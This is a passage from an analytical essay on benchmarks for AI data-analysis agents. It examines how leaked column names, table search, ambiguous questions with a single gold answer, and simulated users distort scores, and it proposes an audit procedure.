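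*AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues that aggregate scores obscure what happens at individual steps. It labels 344 tasks with the skills each one requires, such as handling missing data. The average task needs 23.5 of the benchmark's 433 skills. When an agent falls short, a language model compares the agent's solution with the reference and identifies the skills the agent applied wrongly.

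This describes the analysis in detail, but not the steps before it. Sun and colleagues derived their skills from 6,510 solutions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another and those asking for help usually have their data already. None of the seven broad categories of skill covers finding data or working out what the asker needs, so an agent could do well on all seven and still be unable to help the resident who wants to know about the air.

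### One system, four scores

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers test a system on the same information needs in four conditions. The questions use either privileged or plain wording, and the system either receives the right table or must find it among thousands.

| | Privileged wording | Plain wording | Wording effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table supplied | 80 | 70 | 10 points |
| System must search | 62 | 35 | 27 points |

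Plain wording lowers the score by 10 points when the table is supplied, and searching lowers it by 18 points when the wording is privileged. If these effects were independent, they would add up to a 28-point drop and the system would score 52 with both difficulties, but it scores 35. The additional 17-point drop is an interaction, meaning that plain wording lowers the score more when the system also has to search.

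A simple model shows where the 27 points come from. Let F be the share of questions for which the system finds the right table, and A its accuracy once it has the table. Its score when it has to search is then

S = F × A

This assumes that the system never answers correctly without the table and that questions with easily found tables are no easier to answer. F, the share of questions for which the system finds the table, is 62/80, or 77.5%, with privileged wording and 35/70, or 50%, with plain wording. Plain wording therefore makes the system worse both at finding the table and at using it. Worse searching accounts for 19 to 22 points of the 27-point drop, depending on which change one counts first, and worse column matching accounts for the other 5 to 8.

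The interaction could also go the other way. If the system found the table 77.5% of the time with either wording, the wording effect would be about 8 points (0.775 × 10) in the search condition, compared with 10 points with the table supplied. A wording effect measured in a closed setting can therefore be larger or smaller than the effect in an open one.

A single headline score can't show any of this. Call the system above System A, and suppose that System B scores 66 on privileged questions and 64 on plainly worded ones when the table is supplied, and 62 and 57 when it has to search. A leads by 14 points on a benchmark that uses privileged questions and supplies the table. They tie at 62 on a benchmark that looks like an open test because it requires a search, but still uses privileged questions. For the resident, who uses plain words and doesn't know where the data is, B is better by 22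 points.

### But analysts often know their data

One objection is that privileged questions are realistic for many users. Gomm and colleagues (2025) grant that people who use text-to-SQL know which database they are dealing with. The objection is stronger for DABstep, because Egg and colleagues selected its tasks from real, anonymised queries inside Adyen, where somebody may well talk about fee IDs. For such a person, the plain wording in the invented example is artificial, so 80 is the realistic score.

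This is right for a tool that serves those analysts. But the concession covers only knowing which database to query, not knowing its columns. A new employee in human resources may know that the staff database holds salaries without knowing that the column is called `emp_sal_gr`. The relevant score for that employee is the 70. People who can name the column and specify the method need the least help, although a tool may still save them a lot of time.

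Some evidence also exists on how analysts word their questions when they do have the data. Hu and colleagues asked three experts to write 54 questions about nine files, and had other experts rate these and GPT-4's questions from 1 to 5. GPT-4's questions scored about the same as the human ones for being natural and reasonable (4.70 against 4.66), but clearly higher for being strict enough to have a unique answer (4.74 against 4.14).

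The sample is small, but it suggests that analysts with a file open specify less in their questions than InfiAgent-DABench's questions do. The column names in the Titanic question may therefore be fairly realistic for an analyst, while the prescribed library, encoding and random seed are not. Realism is thus a better justification for the use of column names in such questions than for their level of detail.

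### But agents can look up the columns

Another objection is that agents no longer need to be told a column's name, because they can list the files, print the headers and read the documentation. The agent in the DABstep example did all of this, even with a model from early 2025. With only seven files, a leaked name saves perhaps a command or two, so the objection is sound for collections of that size. It is also consistent with the small gains from perfect retrieval on KramaBench.

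The argument is less convincing when there are thousands of tables. Suppose a table's header and a few sample rows take up 200 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Reading all 4,000 of the city's tables this way would take 800,000 tokens for a single question, and a collection of 40 million files would take 8 billion. An agent would have to search instead, and its success would again depend on whether its search terms match the right table.

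A good agent could narrow the gap by thinking of those terms itself, for example by also searching for "NO2" and "air quality" when given "nitrogen dioxide". The city could also have an agent write a plain description of each table once, for later searches to use. That would reduce the wording effect for `no2_ugm3`, though not for a column like `c15` whose meaning nobody has recorded. It is still unknown whether current agents do this well enough across thousands of tables, and DABstep can't be used to test it because it has only seven files.

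An agent may also read a document and fail to use it. The agent in the fee example missed a rule that it had read a few steps earlier. Egg and colleagues observed that agents generally followed rules stated explicitly in the documents, but were much more likely to fail when a rule was implicit or combined several others. They call this finding preliminary, and newer models are probably better at applying such rules. But a question that includes a column name gives the agent the kind of explicit link that even those agents handled well, while a plainly worded question leaves the agent to make the link itself.

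The wording effect may also appear in the number of steps an agent needs instead of its accuracy. An agent might answer both wordings correctly but need 5 steps for one and 20 for the other. Egg and colleagues allowed their agents 10 steps per task, whereas Jin and colleagues allowed up to 50. The extra exploration would lead to wrong answers under the 10-step limit but might not affect the score under the 50-step limit.

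### Right answers from wrong analyses

Even a perfectly worded question gives limited evidence of analytical skill if the benchmark checks only the final answer. An agent can reach the right number with the wrong method, just as a wrong SQL query can pass by luck. In a 2026 review, Gomm and colleagues found that only a minority of benchmarks check the analysis itself.

*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows how often a faulty analysis can still produce an acceptable answer, because it scores the two separately on 174 causal questions from published research and textbooks. For each question, the system must state its research design, including the treatment, the outcome and the variables it adjusts for, and then estimate the effect. The design counts as correct only if every part of it passes. For example, the system must adjust for all the variables that the reference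 design needs, and for none that would bias the result, such as those that the treatment changes.

GPT-5.3 chose the right general type of design for 81.0% of the questions, but got the whole specification right for only 37.9% (66 questions). Yet 83.3% of its estimates (145) fell within the reference answer's 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. Therefore, at least 79 questions, or 45%, had an estimate within that interval despite a faulty specification.

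That figure overstates the amount of bad analysis. In 28 cases, GPT-5.3 gave the wrong technical name to the effect it was estimating, which need not change the estimate. Excluding these cases still leaves at least 51 questions. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that they accept only one design per question, although others may be defensible.

The clearest examples come from 40 questions that require adjusting for differences between people who received a treatment and those who did not. In 24 of them, all about the effect of home visits on children's development, GPT-5.3 treated the data as a randomised experiment and listed nothing to adjust for, while the reference design adjusts for 25 characteristics, such as birth weight. But the median error of the estimates for the 40 questions was only 4.0%. Since the 24 are more than half of the questions, some of their estimates must have had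 errors no larger than that, and a check of the answers alone would have passed them.

A lucky result may not recur. Another question was how the share of sisters among a man's siblings affects his attitudes to gender roles. The original study used the sex of the next-younger sibling, which is nearly random, to separate the effect of sisters from other differences between families. GPT-5.3 missed this and made an ordinary adjustment instead. On questions that call for this kind of design, its estimates had a median error of 50.1%.

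Rewarding only correct answers can also make an agent's reasoning harder to check. Jin and colleagues measured the share of claims in an agent's answers that they could trace to its recorded evidence. Before its last stage of training, their own model, VeriGraph, had a traceable share of 85.3% and an overall score of 70.4. When the last stage rewarded only the final result, these fell to 76.5% and 65.4. When it also rewarded code that ran and conclusions that followed from their premises, both rose instead, to 87.6% and 73.7. An untraceable claim may still be true, and VeriGraph's design favours this measure, but the comparison between the two kinds of training is fair because both started from the same model.

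A benchmark that grades the analysis itself needs a way to accept several good analyses. For *BLADE*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) had experts independently analyse 12 datasets, each with a research question, such as whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. An analyst might reasonably account for a player's build, for instance by calculating body mass index from height and weight. The experts reviewed one another's decisions and some suggested by GPT-4, and Gu and colleagues kept those found acceptable.

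An agent submits the variables it selects as relevant, the code that prepares the data, and a statistical model. The benchmark runs the code and compares the resulting columns with those from the experts' analyses, so it treats two programs that produce the same column as the same decision. An agent that gets most steps right but misses a later one still receives partial credit. Language models compare the variables and the statistical models, and a manual check of 615 of their outputs found 92–97% correct, depending on the task.

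Unlike an answer check, BLADE tests the analysis but not whether the agent draws the right conclusion from its results. It also took a lot of work to build, which helps explain why it has only 12 datasets. Both BLADE and CausalReasoningBenchmark supply the data, so neither tests whether an agent can find it.

Even when a benchmark inspects the analysis, the wording of its questions can reveal which variables or research design to use. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that BLADE's questions and column names may hint at the relevant variables. In CausalReasoningBenchmark, one question about voting asks for the effect on people whose turnout "is changed by the study's experimental encouragement". That is almost a textbook definition of the group to which one particular research design applies, so an agent can choose the right design by recognising the phrase. The clue remained even though Sawarni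 and colleagues had used AI to look for such clues over several passes. It is hard to remove because without it the question would not specify whose behaviour the estimate should describe.

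## How can a benchmark avoid the shortcut?

Benchmark makers can collect questions from people who have not seen the data, reword existing questions, or restrict what a question writer may take from the data. They can also keep the questions unchanged and report separate scores for privileged and data-independent ones. The main difficulty is that a column name often determines what a question means. Without it, the question may have several valid answers, but most benchmarks accept only one.

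### Questions from people who wanted an answer

Wikidata is a public database of billions of facts. Each fact links an item, such as Leonhard Euler, to a value through a numbered property, such as P184 for "doctoral advisor", so properties work roughly like columns in a table. *SPINACH* (Liu, Semnani and colleagues, 2024) builds a benchmark from the archive of Request a Query, a forum where people ask for help writing Wikidata queries. One user, for example, wanted Euler's academic family tree, with his advisors, their advisors and several generations of students.

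At least one valid query appeared in 2,780 discussions by May 2024. Liu and colleagues kept the 2,171 whose last query returned a result of manageable size, sampled 920 of these and ended up with 320 questions. Three of the researchers, all Wikidata experts, read the discussions, ran test queries and checked one another's work.

The needs are real, but the wording isn't the users' own. The conversations rarely include an exact description of what the final query returns, so the experts wrote each question to match the query, helped by two suggestions from GPT-4o. This is back-formulation again, from a query instead of a news article, and the questions sometimes read like the query. One asks for members of the old Swedish parliament whose party's "Swedish label contains the string" *vilde*. "Label" is Wikidata's term for an item's name, and *vilde* is a Swedish word for a member without a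 party. A historian would probably have asked for the independents.

The users also know something about the data. Liu and colleagues report that users usually arrive with a clear idea of the query they need. Some bring a working query about basketball that they want to adapt to baseball. The selection also excludes needs that Wikidata can't meet, because it leaves out discussions whose final query returned no results.

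Even so, real needs make for a more demanding test. All 320 queries have different structures, while the queries in GrailQA, a much larger synthetic benchmark, share only 116. GPT-4o got none of the questions exactly right without access to Wikidata, so data-free solvability is hardly a problem. The team's own agent, which explores Wikidata before it settles on a query, got 16.4% of the test questions exactly right, compared with 63.1% on an older benchmark with simpler queries. (These are results from 2024, and current agents would presumably do much better on both.)

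The benchmark is small because it required so much expert work. Liu and colleagues estimate that another system would have to beat their agent by about 9 points on the 155 validation questions for the difference to be statistically reliable. KaggleDBQA hid the column names from hired writers, which is easier to scale and gives questions in the writers' own words, but those writers don't need the answers.

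### Rewording the questions

In SPINACH, experts avoided using a property's name unless the question would be ambiguous without it. They would change "what is the point of time of the goal?" to "when does the goal take place?", which means the same thing. But they would not ask where a film takes place, because Wikidata records both where the story is set and where the crew filmed it. They used the property names "narrative location" and "filming location" instead.

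The question writer has to know which distinction the data makes, but can usually express it in words an outsider would use. Hardly anyone says "narrative location", for example, but anyone might ask "where is the film set?", which is just as precise.

Finding those words takes careful work, as it did for LakeQA's annotators. Language models are cheaper but tend to drop other requirements. Open-WikiTable translated its questions into another language and back, but this leaves most of the leaked words in place.

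### Using the data only to check the answer

A question writer could also have full access to the data but use it only to get the answer right. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) tried this with GPT-4 as the writer and Wikipedia articles as the data. GPT-4 received the articles on a topic, such as Fordism, and wrote questions with answers. The aim was for each question to be answerable without the article and for the article to confirm the answer. The tested models never saw the articles.

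The articles made the questions much harder. When GPT-4 wrote economics questions without them, the best models answered every question correctly and the median model scored 95%. With the articles, the best score was 68%. A run of the system cost about $15. Human checkers found errors in about 5% of the answers, similar to the rate in benchmarks made by people. Li and colleagues still consider human checks necessary.

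Wording from the article can still end up in the question. One sample question asks for the ratio of two carbon isotopes in buried organic matter "below normal", and the recorded answer is "2.0 to 2.5% below normal". The phrase "below normal" makes no sense in the question and looks left over from the sentence GPT-4 was using.

The method would also need to change to work for tables. AutoBencher tests what models know, so its questions must be answerable without the source. A question about the city's air should make sense without the table but require the table to answer. A data-free test like DSGym's filter can check the second requirement. AutoBencher's maths questions may be a better example to follow for the rest, because GPT-4 wrote a program with each question and the program's output became the gold answer. For a table, one writer could use the schema to write the query, and another,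 who has seen only a description of the resident's problem, could word the question. The AutoBencher experiments did not include tables, so this remains an idea.

### Labelling the questions

Gomm and colleagues proposed in 2025 that researchers label the questions in existing benchmarks by how fully they are specified and report a score for each class. Researchers could do the same for privilege, since the prompts Gomm and colleagues released are for assigning both kinds of label. This remedy probably takes the least work, because the questions and gold answers don't have to change.

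*AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024), a text-to-SQL benchmark, reports separate scores for ambiguous and unambiguous questions. The best model, Llama 3 70B, found 64.5% of the correct queries for unambiguous questions but only 30.7% for ambiguous ones, a gap that a single average would have hidden.

However, separate scores for privileged and data-independent questions would not measure the wording effect, because the two classes contain different questions. InfiAgent-DABench has about 180 privileged questions and 77 others. If a system scored 85% on the privileged questions and 75% on the rest, the leaked names could be the reason, but the 77 might also be harder. With only 77 questions, the 75% would have a margin of error of about 10 points. The judge would also put some questions in the wrong class.

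### Removing the name can remove the single answer

Underspecified questions, the main difficulty, are common in existing benchmarks. For the 2026 review, Gomm and colleagues had GPT-5 label whether each question makes five things clear: the entities, the period, the place or other domain, the goal and the method. A question could omit a detail that convention supplies. More than half the questions failed in every benchmark except NQ-Tables (31.6% failed) and FeTaQA (47.4%).

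These shares overstate the problem for closed benchmarks. The model was prompted to imagine a researcher who has every table in the world and can't ask for clarification. By that standard, a question about the highest-paid employees fails because it doesn't specify a company, though it is clear to someone with a single employee database. The standard seems right for the open setting. Agreement with a human expert was high (a kappa of 0.869), but it was probably raised by having the expert correct the model's labels instead of labeling the questions from scratch.

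Underspecification would matter less if benchmarks accepted every reasonable answer, but the most common scoring rule is exact matching, which at least 13 of the 23 benchmarks in the review use for some or all of their answers. When there is only one gold answer, a system that chooses a different reasonable reading of the question scores 0 under this rule. A benchmark could record several gold answers and accept a match with any of them, but none of those that Gomm and colleagues analysed does so.

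In the invented air-quality example, removing a column name makes this worse. The borough of Northgate has two sensors, and both worked for all 744 hours of January. The one by a main road averaged 50 micrograms of nitrogen dioxide per cubic metre, and the one in a park averaged 30. In Millfield, the roadside sensor averaged 46 over the whole month, while the park sensor averaged 26 but worked for only 186 hours.

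The average of all Millfield's readings is (744 × 46 + 186 × 26) / 930, or 42, which is higher than Northgate's 40. But if each sensor counts equally, Millfield's average is 36, so Northgate has the worse air. Suppose also that a third borough, Harbourside, had the highest single reading and a fourth, Eastfield, had the most fine dust.

| Question about January 2026 | Reasonable readings | Possible answers |
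|---|---|---|
| Which `borough_cd` has the highest mean `no2_ugm3`? | The plain average of one column | Millfield |
| Which borough had the highest average nitrogen dioxide level? | An average over readings or over sensors | Millfield, Northgate |
| Which borough had the worst air? | Either average, the highest peak, or another pollutant | Millfield, Northgate, Harbourside, Eastfield |

A careful analyst might wonder about the weighting even with the first wording, but `AVG(no2_ugm3)` is its obvious translation. With the second wording, if the gold answer were Millfield, a system that weights the sensors equally would fail despite finding the right table and column. Its answer is arguably better, since Millfield ranks first only because its park sensor was out of order for most of the month.

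Ambiguous rewording can also distort measurements of the wording effect. Suppose a benchmark maker rewords 100 privileged questions, and 40 of the new versions have two equally reasonable readings. A system that finds every table and column but has to guess between the readings would get about 20 of those 40 wrong. Its score would fall from 100% to about 80%, and ambiguity would account for the whole 20-point "wording effect".

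The benchmark maker could restore the single answer by describing the calculation in plain words, for example by adding "averaged over every hourly reading from every sensor in the borough". This phrase names no column, but it reveals that the city has sensors that report every hour, which the resident may not know. AMBROSIA has a similar problem. Its annotators wrote an unambiguous version of each interpretation, and Saparina and Lapata acknowledge that some of these versions may be unnatural and mention parts of the database directly.

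A benchmark maker can add missing details such as the pollutant, the month and the city without giving anything away, because they are part of the resident's view of the problem. The conflict is hardest to avoid when the right method depends on how somebody recorded the data, as it does with the broken sensor.

### Accepting more than one answer

A benchmark can keep the plain wording if it records all the reasonable answers. AMBROSIA has 1,277 ambiguous questions about 846 small databases and gives two or three readings of each question, with the matching SQL. "What activities does each gym offer?" could mean a separate list for each gym or the activities that all the gyms share. "Who issued CD Special?", which is about a savings product, could refer to a bank, a branch or both.

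Saparina and Lapata count a question as ambiguous only if its readings give different results on the database. This criterion is useful because a system can't lose points for a choice of method that doesn't change the answer.

Most existing databases don't contain data that keeps such questions ambiguous, so Saparina and Lapata used a language model to create new ones. They discarded more than half of the initial ideas it generated, and the finished tables have only about three to five rows each. The annotators could see the databases when they wrote the questions, so AMBROSIA addresses the problem of the single answer but not the problem of privileged wording.

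In AMBROSIA, a system should write a query for every reading of an ambiguous question. The strictest score is the share of these questions for which it finds all the readings. Without examples to learn from, no model scored above 1.9%, though these models are from 2024, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones. When a request was for "screenwriters and editors" on a certain type of contract, and the contract could apply to both groups or only to the editors, Llama 3 70B chose both groups about 98% of the time. With a single gold answer, that habit would have given the model nearly full marks or nearly none, depending on which reading the benchmark's makers had in mind.

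Requiring the system to find every reading may be too strict, since the resident would probably prefer one sensible answer with a note on the method to a list of four boroughs. Accepting any recorded answer is closer to that, but it makes guessing easier. In a city with five boroughs, a random guess is right 20% of the time if one answer is accepted and 80% of the time if four are. The benchmark should therefore also require the system to state its reading, and should check that the answer follows from it.

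A benchmark can avoid the shortcut by grading with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer that a grader, usually a language model, checks one by one. According to Gomm and colleagues, DAComp, a benchmark with 100 open-ended analysis tasks, combines such criteria into a weighted score. For the air-quality question, a rubric might require the system to use data from January 2026, explain how it averaged the readings, mention the missing hours in Millfield, and name the borough that its method leads to. An answer of either Millfield or Northgate could then earn full marks.

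Somebody has to write the criteria for every task, which is one reason such benchmarks tend to be small. The grader also needs checking. Language models seem to grade simple descriptive answers well, but GPT-4 was much less reliable on the harder questions in the InfiAgent-DABench pilot.

### Asking the user

A human analyst who wasn't sure what the resident meant would ask. To test at scale whether a system does the same, benchmark makers use a simulated user, a language model that plays the asker and replies to the system's questions. *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025) does this for text-to-SQL with 900 tasks. *ConDABench* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) does it for data analysis, with 1,420 problems that AI agents generated from articles about public datasets. In its tests, newer models solved more of the problems but weren't necessarily better at those that required a long exchange.

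A simulated user can answer the system's questions only if it has information about what the asker wants. BIRD-INTERACT and ConDABench therefore give the simulator the schema and the solution code, in SQL or Python. Both benchmarks prompt the simulator to base its replies on the code without sharing it. Gomm and colleagues warn in the 2026 review that the simulator may still reveal information the system didn't ask for.

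Suppose a system asks the simulated resident whether "worst air" means nitrogen dioxide or pollution in general. A real resident might say "nitrogen dioxide, I suppose, because of the traffic," but a simulator with the gold query in its prompt might ask for the average of `no2_ugm3` for each `borough_cd`. That reply would reintroduce the privileged wording, and an audit of the questions alone would miss it.

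A reply can give too much away even without column names. If the simulator replies with "a plain average of all the hourly readings", it settles a choice that most residents have never thought about. A system could then score well by asking many questions, even if it can't choose a sensible method itself. In their review, Gomm and colleagues describe this leak as a risk but did not measure how often it happens.

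A benchmark called COTA gives its simulator a long description of the need, divided into smaller questions, and a sample of the table's contents. That should reveal less about the method than solution code does, though the sample could still leak stored values or column names. A stricter simulator would be given only what the resident knows, and would answer a question about sensor weights with "I don't know, whatever makes sense." The system would then have to choose the weights itself, so the benchmark would again need several accepted answers or a rubric.

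In studies cited by Gomm and colleagues, simulated users also lost track of their goals over several turns or responded unrealistically. A good score with a simulated resident is therefore only moderate evidence that a system would serve a real one well.

### Auditing an existing benchmark

Researchers who want to use an existing benchmark for the open setting could check it with the following procedure. Most steps have some supporting evidence, but the procedure as a whole is only a proposal.

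| Step | Tested or only proposed? |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down who the asker is and what they know about the data. | Proposed. It follows from the definition of privilege. |
| 2. Label privileged questions with the released prompts, and have a person check a sample. | Tested on 24 benchmarks across the two surveys by Gomm and colleagues. |
| 3. Run the questions without the data, and set aside those that several models answer correctly. | Tested in DSGym. |
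| 4. Label underspecified questions, then run a query for each reasonable reading to see whether the answer changes. | The labels are tested. AMBROSIA compares the results of different readings, but on databases built for that purpose. |
| 5. Add details that the asker would know. If several answers remain, accept them all or use a rubric. | AMBROSIA tests several recorded readings and DAComp uses rubrics. Using them to repair an existing benchmark is a proposal. |
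| 6. Reword a sample of privileged questions, keep the gold queries, and compare the scores on each pair. | Tested for column matching with synonyms in Spider-Syn. Proposed for table search. |
| 7. If there is a simulated user, search its replies for column names, stored values and unrequested details of the method. | Proposed. |
| 8. Report separate scores for privileged and data-independent questions. | Proposed. AMBROSIA does the equivalent for ambiguity. |

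The human check in step 2 should cover far more than the nine or so questions per benchmark in the 2026 review. A team auditing one benchmark could label 150 of its questions and get a much better idea of how far to trust the judge on that kind of data.

Rewording questions in step 6 can create new ambiguity, so the reworded questions need to go through step 4 before anyone compares the scores. Someone who hasn't seen the table should also read each reworded question and explain what they think it means. If their explanation doesn't match the gold query, the rewording has changed the question, and the pair should not count towards the wording effect.
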